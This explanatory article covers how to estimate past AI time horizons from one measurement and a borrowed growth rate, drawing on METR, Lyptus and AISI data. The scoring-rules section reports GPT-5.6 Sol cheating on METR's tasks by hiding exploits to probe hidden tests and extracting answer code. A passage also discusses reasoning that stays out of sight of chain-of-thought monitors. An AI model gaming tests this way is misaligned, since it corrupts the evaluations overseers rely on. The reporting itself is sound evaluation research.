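# Estimating past AI capability from one measurement and a borrowed growth rate

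## What it means to extrapolate backward from one measurement

Extrapolating backward from one measurement means estimating how capable AI systems were at an earlier date, when nobody measured them. The forecaster has one dated measurement, the anchor, and wants an earlier value, the starting value. A single measurement doesn't show how fast the capability grew, so the forecaster uses a borrowed rate, which is a growth rate measured on another task, in another field or over another period, and applies it backward from the anchor. The calculation is simple, and most of the difficulty lies in deciding whether the borrowed rate suits the capability being estimated.

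A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. Suppose a model released today has a time horizon of 4 hours at auditing company accounts, meaning it succeeds about half the time on audits that take an accountant 4 hours. An analyst wants to know the time horizon of the best model from three years ago, but nobody tested earlier models on audits.

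If time horizons grow exponentially, they have a fixed doubling time, the time in which the quantity doubles. Every doubling time that the analyst steps back halves the value. In logarithms to base 2:

log₂(starting value) = log₂(anchor) − elapsed time ÷ doubling time

If the doubling time is 6 months, the time horizon doubled six times over the past three years, a 64-fold increase. Dividing today's anchor of 240 minutes by 64 gives an estimate of 3.75 minutes for the best model of three years ago. If the doubling time is 12 months, the time horizon doubled only three times, an 8-fold increase, and the estimate is 30 minutes. Both calculations use the same anchor, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed doubling time, which nobody measured on audits.

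For a quantity that falls over time, such as a price, the formula uses a halving time instead of a doubling time and a plus sign instead of a minus sign. The starting value is therefore higher than the anchor.

### The usual source of the rate

Forecasters who borrow a rate for AI capabilities usually take it from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates what AI models can do on their own. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its time-horizon series. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, that take a human between 1 second and 30 hours: picking out a shell script in a list of four files takes 3 seconds, for example, and speeding up a trading simulator with custom graphics-processor code takes 8 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and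 estimated the rest. They then ran AI models on the same tasks, about eight times per task, and fitted a curve for each model:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which equals one half at zero. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4 (2023) a horizon of about 4 minutes, roughly the time a human takes to look up a fact on Google.

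The time horizon measures task difficulty by how long the tasks take humans. People often misread it as how long an AI can work unattended, but the AI is typically several times faster than the human. The 50% is an average success rate across tasks of about that length, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

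Kwa and colleagues estimated the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. They used frontier models, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* defines as models with a higher horizon than any before them. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). Because the line was fitted to record-setting models, it suits an anchor that also set a record. An analyst who starts from a mediocre model and extrapolates backward at the frontier's growth rate gets an estimate for an equally mediocre model at the earlier date.

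With METR's doubling time of seven months, the audit example gives a starting value of just under 7 minutes. That doubling time comes from software, which may not be the right field to borrow from, since doubling times range from about 3 months on a mock mathematics contest to about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software.

### Why the early value is missing

The test is often newer than the model. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were several years old when METR published its first time horizons. By the time a test exists, the developer may have withdrawn the model. OpenAI no longer offers the original GPT-3 through its API. When METR (2026) moved its time horizon series to a larger set of 228 tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

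A model can also fail every task on the test. OpenAI's davinci-002, a stand-in for GPT-3, scored zero on both of METR's suites of longer tasks. A zero shows that the model's horizon is below the range of the test but doesn't show how far below, because fitting a success curve requires some successes.

In many cases nobody ran the study. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and in August 2026 its tracker page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models with no time horizon. The gaps are larger outside software. A later note from METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes but gives no such figure for any earlier model, so the anchor is a single value rather than part of a series.

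### Running the old models again

If an old model still runs, researchers can recover a missing past value by giving the model today's test. The result is better than any extrapolation because it doesn't depend on a borrowed growth rate. METR's series goes back to 2019 only because its researchers tested older models this way.

METR's first attempt covered nine models from 2023 and 2024 on two existing suites: HCAST, whose tasks take humans from a minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench, which has seven research-engineering problems of 8 hours each. Across all nine models, the horizon doubled about every six months, but only two of them dated from 2023, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months. METR's original estimate of the horizon for GPT-4, released in March 2023, was 5.4 minutes. Extrapolating back four years from that estimate, to around the release of GPT-2, gives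 a horizon of a little over a second at the six-month rate and about 5 thousandths of a second at the three-month rate.

Kwa and colleagues instead built a third suite, called SWAA, of 66 single-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and ran the old models on it. They wrote the tasks before seeing any AI attempt them, to avoid fitting the test to the models. The average success rates for the three oldest models were as follows.

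| Model tested | Stands for | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | itself | 0.40 | not run, zero imputed | not run, zero imputed |
| davinci-002 | GPT-3 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | GPT-3.5 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

GPT-2's horizon is based on measured scores for the short tasks and assumed scores of zero for the long ones. GPT-2 can't process enough text at once to work with METR's agent software, so the researchers filled in zeros because the far more capable davinci-002 had scored zero. The assumption is hard to dispute, and removing the filled-in zeros made a negligible difference to their results. The GPT-3 scores were measured using davinci-002, a substitute that OpenAI advertises as equivalent, but the paper pairs them with the original GPT-3's release date.

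Guessing is a weaker spot because some SWAA tasks are multiple-choice questions that a random answer gets right a quarter of the time, and the fitted curve does not account for this. Kwa and colleagues note that this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and does not meaningfully change their results. According to the later METR note, the slope changes little whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. For the starting value, however, that range is a sixfold uncertainty, which is still far narrower than the 256-fold gap between the two extrapolations from GPT-4.

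Models can also become difficult or impossible to re-run. METR's 2026 revision carries over the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because new ones would have required significant changes to the agent software. METR ran the new tasks on an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, using its old infrastructure, before those models were retired.

### Two methods with similar names

Forecasters also test their methods by fitting a trend to part of a record, predicting the rest and comparing the predictions with the known data. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, fits METR's trend only to frontier models released before what it calls the coding-agent break, then compares the predictions with the horizons of later models. Kwa and colleagues did a similar check backward. They extended the 2023–2025 trend to 2019 and found that its slope, a doubling every 172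 days, agreed with the full record within the margin of error. These checks require measurements from other dates, so a forecaster who has only one measurement can do the same arithmetic but can't check the resulting estimate.

Planners use "backcasting" to mean choosing a desired future, such as an emissions target for 2050, and working back to the steps that would lead there. Unlike backward extrapolation, this doesn't use a past growth rate or make a claim about what was true at an earlier date.

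### Where errors enter

The formula has two inputs, the anchor and the rate, and it assumes a shape for the curve between the two dates. An error in the anchor changes the past estimate by the same factor, regardless of the date. If the true horizon today is 2 hours and not 4, for example, the past estimate halves too. An error in the rate has a larger effect the further back the estimate goes. Doubling times of 6 and 12 months give estimates that differ by a factor of 2 one year back, 8 three years back and 64 six years back.

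A forward forecast by Kwa and colleagues is also more sensitive to the doubling time than to the starting horizon. It starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, assumes a doubling time of 218 days, and reaches a horizon of one working month after 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon delays that date by 0.6 years, while using a doubling time twice as long delays it by 4.8 years.

Within METR's own series, though, the anchor is less certain than the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, re-analysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Over three years, a 10% error in a seven-month doubling time changes the starting value by a factor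 of 1.4 to 1.5. Anchors taken from the newest models may be even less certain. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it describes AI R&D-relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A borrowed rate is still risky, because the 10% covers only the uncertainty in METR's doubling time for software. Applying that rate to audits introduces a separate error, which re-analysing software tasks cannot reveal.

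The shape of the curve is easier to overlook, because the formula has no symbol for it. A constant doubling time means a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Kwa and colleagues found that such a line fitted their data very well (R² of at least 0.96) and that linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly. With only 12 frontier models, they chose not to try curves with more parameters. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent re-analysis, disputes in its title that the data can determine the curve's shape. METR's more recent figures show a doubling every 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days over the whole period, which is at least a reason to doubt that one rate applies to the whole past.

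Equal ratios of task time also don't always correspond to equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI and compared that with the time it takes humans. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. Both answers in the audit example, 3.75 minutes and 30 minutes, fall within that flat stretch. If audits behaved like software tasks, a model at 3.75 minutes and one at 30 would differ fairly little in what they could do, despite the eightfold gap.

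## How errors in the anchor reach the estimate

If the measured anchor is k times the true value, the formula for running it backward becomes:

log₂(k × true anchor) − elapsed time ÷ doubling time = log₂(true starting value) + log₂ k

The extra term, log₂ k, doesn't depend on the elapsed time, so an anchor that is double the true value also doubles the estimated starting value, however far back the estimate goes. On a logarithmic chart, the error moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

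Uncertainty in the anchor carries through to the estimate in the same way. METR gives Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At a doubling time of seven months, the estimate for one year earlier is 88 minutes, with a range of 33 minutes to 6.2 hours. For three years earlier, it is 8 minutes, with a range of 3 to 35 minutes. The range gets narrower in minutes, but its upper end is always about 11 times its lower end.

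An anchor error can also be expressed as time. An error of a factor of k equals log₂ k doubling times. If the doubling time is seven months, a twofold error therefore produces the horizon of a model from seven months later or earlier than the intended date.

### Scoring rules

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before its release, and the resulting horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one case, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had run on the same agent software.

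R&D World reported the horizons that METR got from three ways of scoring those runs. The last column below shows each horizon projected back three years, assuming a doubling time of seven months.

| Cheating runs count as | 50% horizon | Starting value three years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| failures | 11.3 hours | 19 minutes |
| nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 2 hours |
| successes | over 270 hours | over 7.6 hours |

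METR normally counts cheating as failure, which assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success assumes it could have. Discarding the runs avoids both assumptions. But, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, it also throws away data from some of the most informative tasks. The confidence interval for the 71-hour figure runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

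A forecaster who has to pick one should probably use 11.3 hours, because METR's growth rate comes from horizons scored by the same rule. That makes the starting value comparable with METR's other figures, but it will still be too low if Sol could have legitimately solved some of the tasks it cheated on.

### Too few long tasks

To measure a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, and it is running out of the second kind. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest problems in the suite. The interval extends further above the estimate (a factor of 5.5) than below it (a factor of 2.4). For Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, METR reported "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Projecting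 back three years from that anchor gives a starting value of at least 27 minutes, with a range of 14 to 93 minutes. The starting value keeps the "at least" because a lower bound on the anchor gives only a lower bound on the starting value.

Having too few tasks distorted horizon estimates well before models reached the top of the suite. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of between 1 and 4 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks of 1 to 2 hours, but METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model failed all six tasks of 2 to 4 hours, and those failures pulled the whole fitted curve down. The six were mostly cybersecurity contests, and the post's author suspects that Anthropic had been cautious about training the model in that field. If so, weakness in cybersecurity lowered the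 model's estimated horizon for software work in general.

Small differences in score also produce large differences in horizon. According to a commenter under the post, average success rates on METR's tasks were 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.5's horizon is about double GPT-5's and triple o3's.

METR's newest measurements, published by Kinniment and colleagues in November 2026, use harder tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks are estimated to take humans much longer than the old ones, and others are more open-ended. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Longer tasks should help to set an upper limit on the horizons of strong models. But an estimated human time is less reliable than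 a measured one, and a model may fail an open-ended task because it requires judgement rather than because it is long. So an anchor from the new tasks can't automatically be combined with a growth rate from the old ones.

### Modelling choices and human times

A model's measured horizon can change without anyone re-running the model. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical modelling, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, listed in February as 14 hours 30 minutes, fell to about 12 hours. An uncorrected anchor could therefore be up to 25% too high, equivalent to a little over two months of progress at a doubling time of seven months.

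The human times behind the horizons also depend on METR's choices. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR has no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. Where several people completed a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, and it says the ordinary average would be about 25% higher. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for those attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. Timing the best engineers at AI companies would lower horizons, since they would finish sooner.

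These conventions move all of METR's horizons in the same direction, so their effects largely cancel when a forecaster compares the starting value with another METR horizon. The effects remain if the anchor comes from a group that timed people differently, or if the forecaster wants to know how much human work the earlier model could really have replaced.

The choice of curve affects the anchor more than the growth rate. Another commenter under *How to game the METR plot* re-estimated the horizons without assuming a logistic curve. The intervals were slightly wider, and the trend looked much the same. That is reassuring for someone who needs only the growth rate, but a forecaster with a single anchor has to rely on one of the individual horizon estimates.

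### The test budget

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Testers often limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, and this limit can change the measured horizon considerably. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's method to 291 offensive cybersecurity tasks, with the participation of ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Projecting back three years with a seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of about 5 minutes from the first anchor and about 18 minutes from the second.

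Each anchor correctly describes what the model does with a given budget. Errors arise when the forecaster applies that budget to an earlier model. Suppose the growth rate comes from tests at two million tokens, and the earlier model would have gained nothing from the other eight million. The larger anchor then makes the starting value 3.4 times too high. In its original study, METR gave models enough computation for their performance to level off, so its growth rate best suits an anchor measured the same way.

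### Horizons from a single score

METR's full method needs results on individual tasks, but many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage. One percentage can't determine both the horizon h and the slope β of the success curve. In its comparison of domains, METR therefore assumes a slope of about 0.6, the average on its own software tasks. It then looks for the value of h that satisfies:

average over all tasks of σ(0.6 × (log₂ h − log₂ t)) = published score

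Here t is again the time a human needs for each task. A slope of 0.6 means that the odds of failure multiply by 1.8 each time task length doubles. For multiple-choice tests, METR also allows for lucky guesses. An anchor obtained this way already contains one borrowed number before the forecaster borrows a growth rate.

The estimated horizon can depend heavily on the assumed slope. Suppose every audit in a benchmark takes an accountant one hour and a model passes 80% of them. The formula then reduces to log₂ h = ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ÷ β, where h is the horizon in hours and β is the slope. A slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of 5 hours. If the true slope for audits is 1.2, the horizon is 2.2 hours, and if it is 0.3, the horizon is 25 hours. A model that passes exactly half the audits has a horizon of one hour at any slope, so a wrong slope causes the largest errors when the score is far from 50%. At very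 high scores, small improvements also change the estimate a lot. With the slope fixed at 0.6, an improvement from 94% to 97% raises the horizon from 24 hours to 55.

METR checked the shortcut on its own suite, where it could also apply the full method. The two methods gave horizons that were usually within 25% of each other and always within a factor of 2. METR attributes most of the difference to how the full method weights similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* reproduced the growth trend from METR's overall scores using a fixed slope of 0.7. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope shared by all models predicted unseen results on METR's tasks better than a separate slope for each model on 11 of 12 measures. Because all three results concern the software tasks that supplied the slope, they are good evidence for sharing a slope between models but little evidence for sharing one between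 fields.

On other benchmarks the assumption often fails:

- On LiveCodeBench, which consists of competitive-programming problems, the true slope is much higher than 0.6. The shortcut turned o4-mini's high scores into horizons that were much too long.
- On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, the slope gets shallower as models approach the top of the scale, so no fixed value suits both weak and strong models.
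- On Video-MME, which asks questions about videos, length hardly predicts difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos under 2 minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those scores puts its 50% point beyond 1,000 minutes.

METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half the models have a slope below 0.25. That test requires results broken down by task or by difficulty. A forecaster with only an overall score can't run it, so they can't tell whether the benchmark resembles METR's software tasks or Video-MME.

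### Record-setting models

A record-setting anchor suits METR's growth rate, but its measurement tends to be too high, because a model is more likely to set a record when measurement error raises its result. Suppose three companies release equally capable models at about the same time, and each measurement has a 95% interval of a factor of 2 in either direction, which METR gives as the historical size of its error bars. If the errors are independent, the highest of the three measurements will typically be about 35% above the true value. With an interval as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, it will typically be about 75% above. The real bias is probably smaller, because the models take the same tests and so share some of the error.

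A model that sets a record can also really be ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier. Lee writes that nobody can yet say whether such a jump is real or a statistical artifact. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about 4.5 months ahead of the trend. One reader of *How to game the METR plot* looked at its success rates on tasks of different lengths, estimated by eye that the real lead was one or two months, and attributed much of the rest to curve fitting.

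The error in the starting value is the same whichever explanation is right. If the anchor is 4.5 months ahead of the trend, the estimate for any earlier date is too, which makes it about 1.6 times too high with a seven-month doubling time. A forecaster with a whole series of measurements could avoid most of this error by starting from the fitted line instead of the latest model. The line would still be slightly high, because METR fits it only to record-setting models.

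### The date of the anchor

An error in the anchor's date acts like an error in its value. If the date is wrong by m months, the estimate is wrong by a factor of 2 to the power of m ÷ doubling time in months, however far the estimate is from the anchor. A six-month error has the following effect:

| Doubling time | Factor by which the starting value is wrong |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.0 |
| 4 months | 2.8 |
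| 7 months | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 1.4 |
| 20 months | 1.2 |

An error of six months is plausible because companies use models internally before releasing them, and may never release some of them. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal work for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models from that assessment, whose training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026. The oldest had existed for at least three months when METR published the assessment on 5 November.

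Whether to use the release date depends on the question. Suppose a model finished training in December and came out the following June. The release date works for estimating the best publicly available model three years before that June, and METR's trend uses release dates. To estimate the best model that existed anywhere at that time, including inside companies, a forecaster should count back two and a half years from December. Counting back three years from June would make this estimate too low by a factor of 1.8 if capability doubles every seven months.

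Including internal models can also change the measured growth rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that including them raised the estimated speed-up in progress since October 2025 from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

Even with consistent release dates, a small error remains because the best available model improves in steps. If records come four months apart, the best available model on a random day is two months old on average. A trend line through the release dates then overstates that model's horizon by about 22%, assuming horizons double every seven months.

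## When a growth rate from another field can be borrowed

Forecasters can test a borrowed growth rate in fields where researchers have measured both early and recent models. They can estimate the early values using only one recent measurement and another field's growth rate, then compare the estimates with the measured values.

### METR's comparison of fields

In July 2025 METR examined whether the growth it had found in software also occurred in other fields. It chose nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many frontier models and some basis for estimating how long the tasks take people, and compared them with its own suite. The subjects included science questions, contest mathematics, competitive programming, operating a computer through its screen, and Tesla's self-driving software.

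Many of the benchmarks had no human timings, so METR estimated them. Thomas Kwa, one of its researchers, timed himself on 28 mathematics problems and solved 24 of them. For competitive programming, he assumed 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on how long such problems had taken him while preparing for job interviews. For a mock mathematics contest, he divided the exam's 180 minutes among its 15 questions, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. METR warns that the trends are fairly sensitive to these task lengths and that the result for any single benchmark is noisy.

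For driving, METR instead used crowdsourced records of how far Teslas travel before the driver has to take over, and converted miles to minutes by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. If takeovers happen at a constant rate, once every k minutes on average, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This equals one half when t = k × ln 2, so the 50% horizon is about 69% of the average time between takeovers.

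Horizons for science questions, mathematics and programming were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every 2 to 6 months. The horizon on METR's own task suite was about 100 minutes and had doubled about every 4 months since 2024. Horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software took about 20 months to double. METR found no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

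The computer-use result shows why a forecaster should treat levels and rates separately. If two fields have the same doubling time, the ratio between their horizons stays constant, and one field trails the other by a fixed period:

lag = log₂(ratio of horizons) × doubling time

With a ratio of 50 and a doubling time of 4 months, the lag is about 23 months, which matches METR's observation that computer use was about two years behind. A forecaster could have estimated early models' computer-use horizon fairly closely by measuring computer use once and extrapolating backward at the software growth rate. Assuming that those models were as good at operating a computer as they were at software would have given an estimate about 50 times too high.

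However, growth rates don't always transfer between fields. A seven-month doubling time produces 35-fold growth over three years. The horizon on the mock mathematics contest doubled about every 3 months, which would produce about 4,100-fold growth in that time, so borrowing the seven-month rate would make the estimated starting value 116 times too high. Tesla's software would grow only 3.5-fold, so the estimate would be 10 times too low. Tesla may also be a poor guide to self-driving in general. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed to calculate a horizon.

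The three-year figures also extend some of these rates beyond the data. METR calculated each doubling time over the period in which frontier models progressed from a benchmark's shortest tasks to its longest. If the tasks are all of similar length, that period can be short, and the doubling time shows little about earlier growth.

### Benchmarks may favour fast-moving fields

METR warns that researchers may choose benchmark subjects where they expect progress soon. If so, its comparison contains too many fast-moving fields, and a typical rate from it would be too fast for a field that nobody had thought worth testing. Using that rate to work backward from a single measurement would make the estimate of past capability too low.

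Benchmark tasks are also nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easier for companies to train models on similar tasks. METR expects real work to be harder than the benchmarks but doesn't know whether the gap is a constant factor or a difference in growth rate. If the forecaster measures the anchor on real work, a constant factor won't bias the estimate, but a difference in growth rate still will. Self-driving, the only subject in the comparison that METR didn't measure with a benchmark, had the slowest growth, although one case is weak evidence.

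The benchmarks also leave out large parts of the economy. METR notes that they barely cover the skills that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on. Computer use was the only area with short horizons. Its growth rate was similar to software's, but one example can't show whether fields that start far behind usually keep pace.

### Three measurements of hacking ability

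Cybersecurity is a better test because several groups have measured it with METR's method. Sean Peters, a software engineer, published the first of these studies in July 2025 as a research note, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*. He used 552 tasks from five benchmarks, which he estimated would take humans between half a second and 25 hours. The frontier horizon doubled about every 5 months, and the best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure for software at the time.

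Peters suspects that part of the tenfold gap comes from the human completion times he used. For the hardest tasks, he used the time the first team took to solve the problem in a competition, and elite competitors are probably faster than the developers METR hired. Hacking may also be harder for models, since one wrong step can ruin an attack without giving useful feedback.

The study had a small budget. Peters estimated most of the human times with help from AI and ran each model only once per task. His trend includes no models released between March 2022 and June 2024, partly because companies had withdrawn some he wanted to test, including GPT-4.

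Peters says in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, a page about one of his grants, that his work led to the founding of Lyptus Research. The 2026 Lyptus study kept all five of his benchmarks and added two that use real software vulnerabilities. Clark (2026) quotes its main results in *Import AI 452*: the horizon doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 onward and every 5.7 months from 2024 onward. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two strongest models, reached a horizon of 3.2 hours.

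The two studies disagree considerably even though they aren't independent. The best models in Peters's study had a horizon of 6 minutes in mid-2025, and the best in Lyptus's reached 3.2 hours in February 2026. That is a 32-fold increase in eight months, whereas horizons growing at Lyptus's recent rate would increase only about 2.6-fold. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the tasks, the human times and the way the researchers ran the models.

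The gap is even larger for GPT-2, the oldest model. A 5-month doubling time implies a horizon of a few hundredths of a second, well below the shortest task in Peters's study. The Decoder reports a Lyptus figure of 30 seconds.

A third series comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the horizon at 80% reliability and limits every model to the same number of tokens so that results are comparable over time. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know yet whether they represent a new trend. Only six of its tasks take 8 hours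 or more, so it can barely measure models this strong.

### Running a cyber anchor back to GPT-2

Lyptus measured both ends of its series, so its data can test a borrowed rate. Here the anchor is Claude Opus 4.6, at 3.2 hours in February 2026, and GPT-2 is treated as unmeasured. The version of GPT-2 that Peters used dates from November 2019, 75 months before the anchor. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three software growth rates for different periods. The table compares the GPT-2 estimates from those rates with the estimates from Lyptus's own cyber rates.

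| Rate used | Estimated GPT-2 horizon | Compared with the 30 seconds measured |
|---|---|---|
| Software, 2019 onward (196 days) | 3.6 seconds | 8 times too low |
| Software, 2023 onward (131 days) | 0.07 seconds | 460 times too low |
| Software, 2024 onward (89 days) | 0.0002 seconds | about 140,000 times too low |
| Cyber, 2019 onward (9.8 months) | 57 seconds | 1.9 times too high |
| Cyber, 2024 onward (5.7 months) | 1.3 seconds | 24 times too low |

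The best borrowed rate gives an estimate that is off by a factor of 8, or by a factor of 21 if the forecaster dates GPT-2 to February 2019, when OpenAI released the smallest version. Even the correct cyber rate gives an estimate that is off by almost a factor of 2, partly because the anchor, Opus 4.6, was ahead of Lyptus's trend.

Comparing horizons across the two fields also shows that their growth rates differed. GPT-2's horizon was 30 seconds for hacking and about 2 seconds for software, a ratio of about 15. Opus 4.6's horizon was 3.2 hours for hacking and about 12 hours for software, a ratio of about a quarter. If both fields had grown at the same rate, the ratio would have stayed the same. Different methods of timing people may explain some of the change, but a constant difference in timing would have affected both models equally.

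### Reasoning without written steps

A second test concerns what models can do without a chain of thought, the intermediate steps they write out before answering. Safety researchers care about this because they can check a chain of thought for dangerous plans, but they can't easily read reasoning that stays inside the model. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Cairns Woodruff, 2026) presents measurements from a project involving Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

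Researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. They used prompts and output format restrictions to prevent the models from writing any reasoning before answering. For some questions, they had human solving times or measured them in small trials. For the rest, they used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7, guided by examples of human times. They then fitted success curves in the same way as METR.

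GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about 3 minutes. The horizon had doubled every 373 days, compared with the 182 days that Ward and colleagues cite for METR's software tasks, where models may write out their reasoning. Suppose that a forecaster had only the GPT-5.5 result and borrowed the faster rate:

| Doubling time | Growth over three years | Horizon three years before GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 182 days (borrowed) | 65-fold | 2.8 seconds |
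| 373 days (measured trend) | about 8-fold | 23 seconds |

The borrowed rate makes the starting value about 8 times too low. Seven years back, around the time of GPT-2, it gives about a hundredth of a second, while the measured trend gives 1.6 seconds, so the estimate is about 150 times too low.

The real error over the last three years may be larger than 8-fold. According to Ward and colleagues, the two trends diverged after GPT-4, which OpenAI released about three years before GPT-5.5. If the no-reasoning horizon grew at close to METR's rate until GPT-4, it must have grown more slowly than its long-run average afterwards, and the 23-second estimate would also be too low.

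However, the 95% confidence interval for the 373-day doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes METR's 182 days. The ends of that interval give a horizon three years earlier of about 2 seconds and about 60 seconds, so the borrowed estimate of 2.8 seconds is low but not impossible. The researchers also measured question difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to find the answer. On that scale the horizon doubled every 437 days, with an interval of 341 to 571. This supports slower growth, though twice as many tokens doesn't necessarily mean twice as much human time.

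### The same models

These tests suggest several conditions for borrowing a rate. The rate and the anchor should come from the same group of models, but that isn't enough. The no-reasoning study's series and METR's both follow the frontier from GPT-2 onward, yet one horizon grew about half as fast as the other.

A group of models that trails the frontier by a constant lag can still have a similar growth rate. For example, Lyptus found that the best open-weight model it tested (one that anyone can download and run) was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier in hacking. If that lag never changed, open-weight models would have the same doubling time as closed ones but would be less capable at any given time.

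In practice, the lag between open-weight and closed models changes. AISI estimates that the leading open-weight model of June 2026 trailed the frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. Based on the midpoints of these ranges, the lag narrowed by 2.5 months. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a forecaster who extrapolated back from an open-weight anchor using the closed models' growth rate would overestimate the starting value by a factor of about 1.4. This error is small compared with the others in these tests, so a modest mismatch between models may be acceptable.

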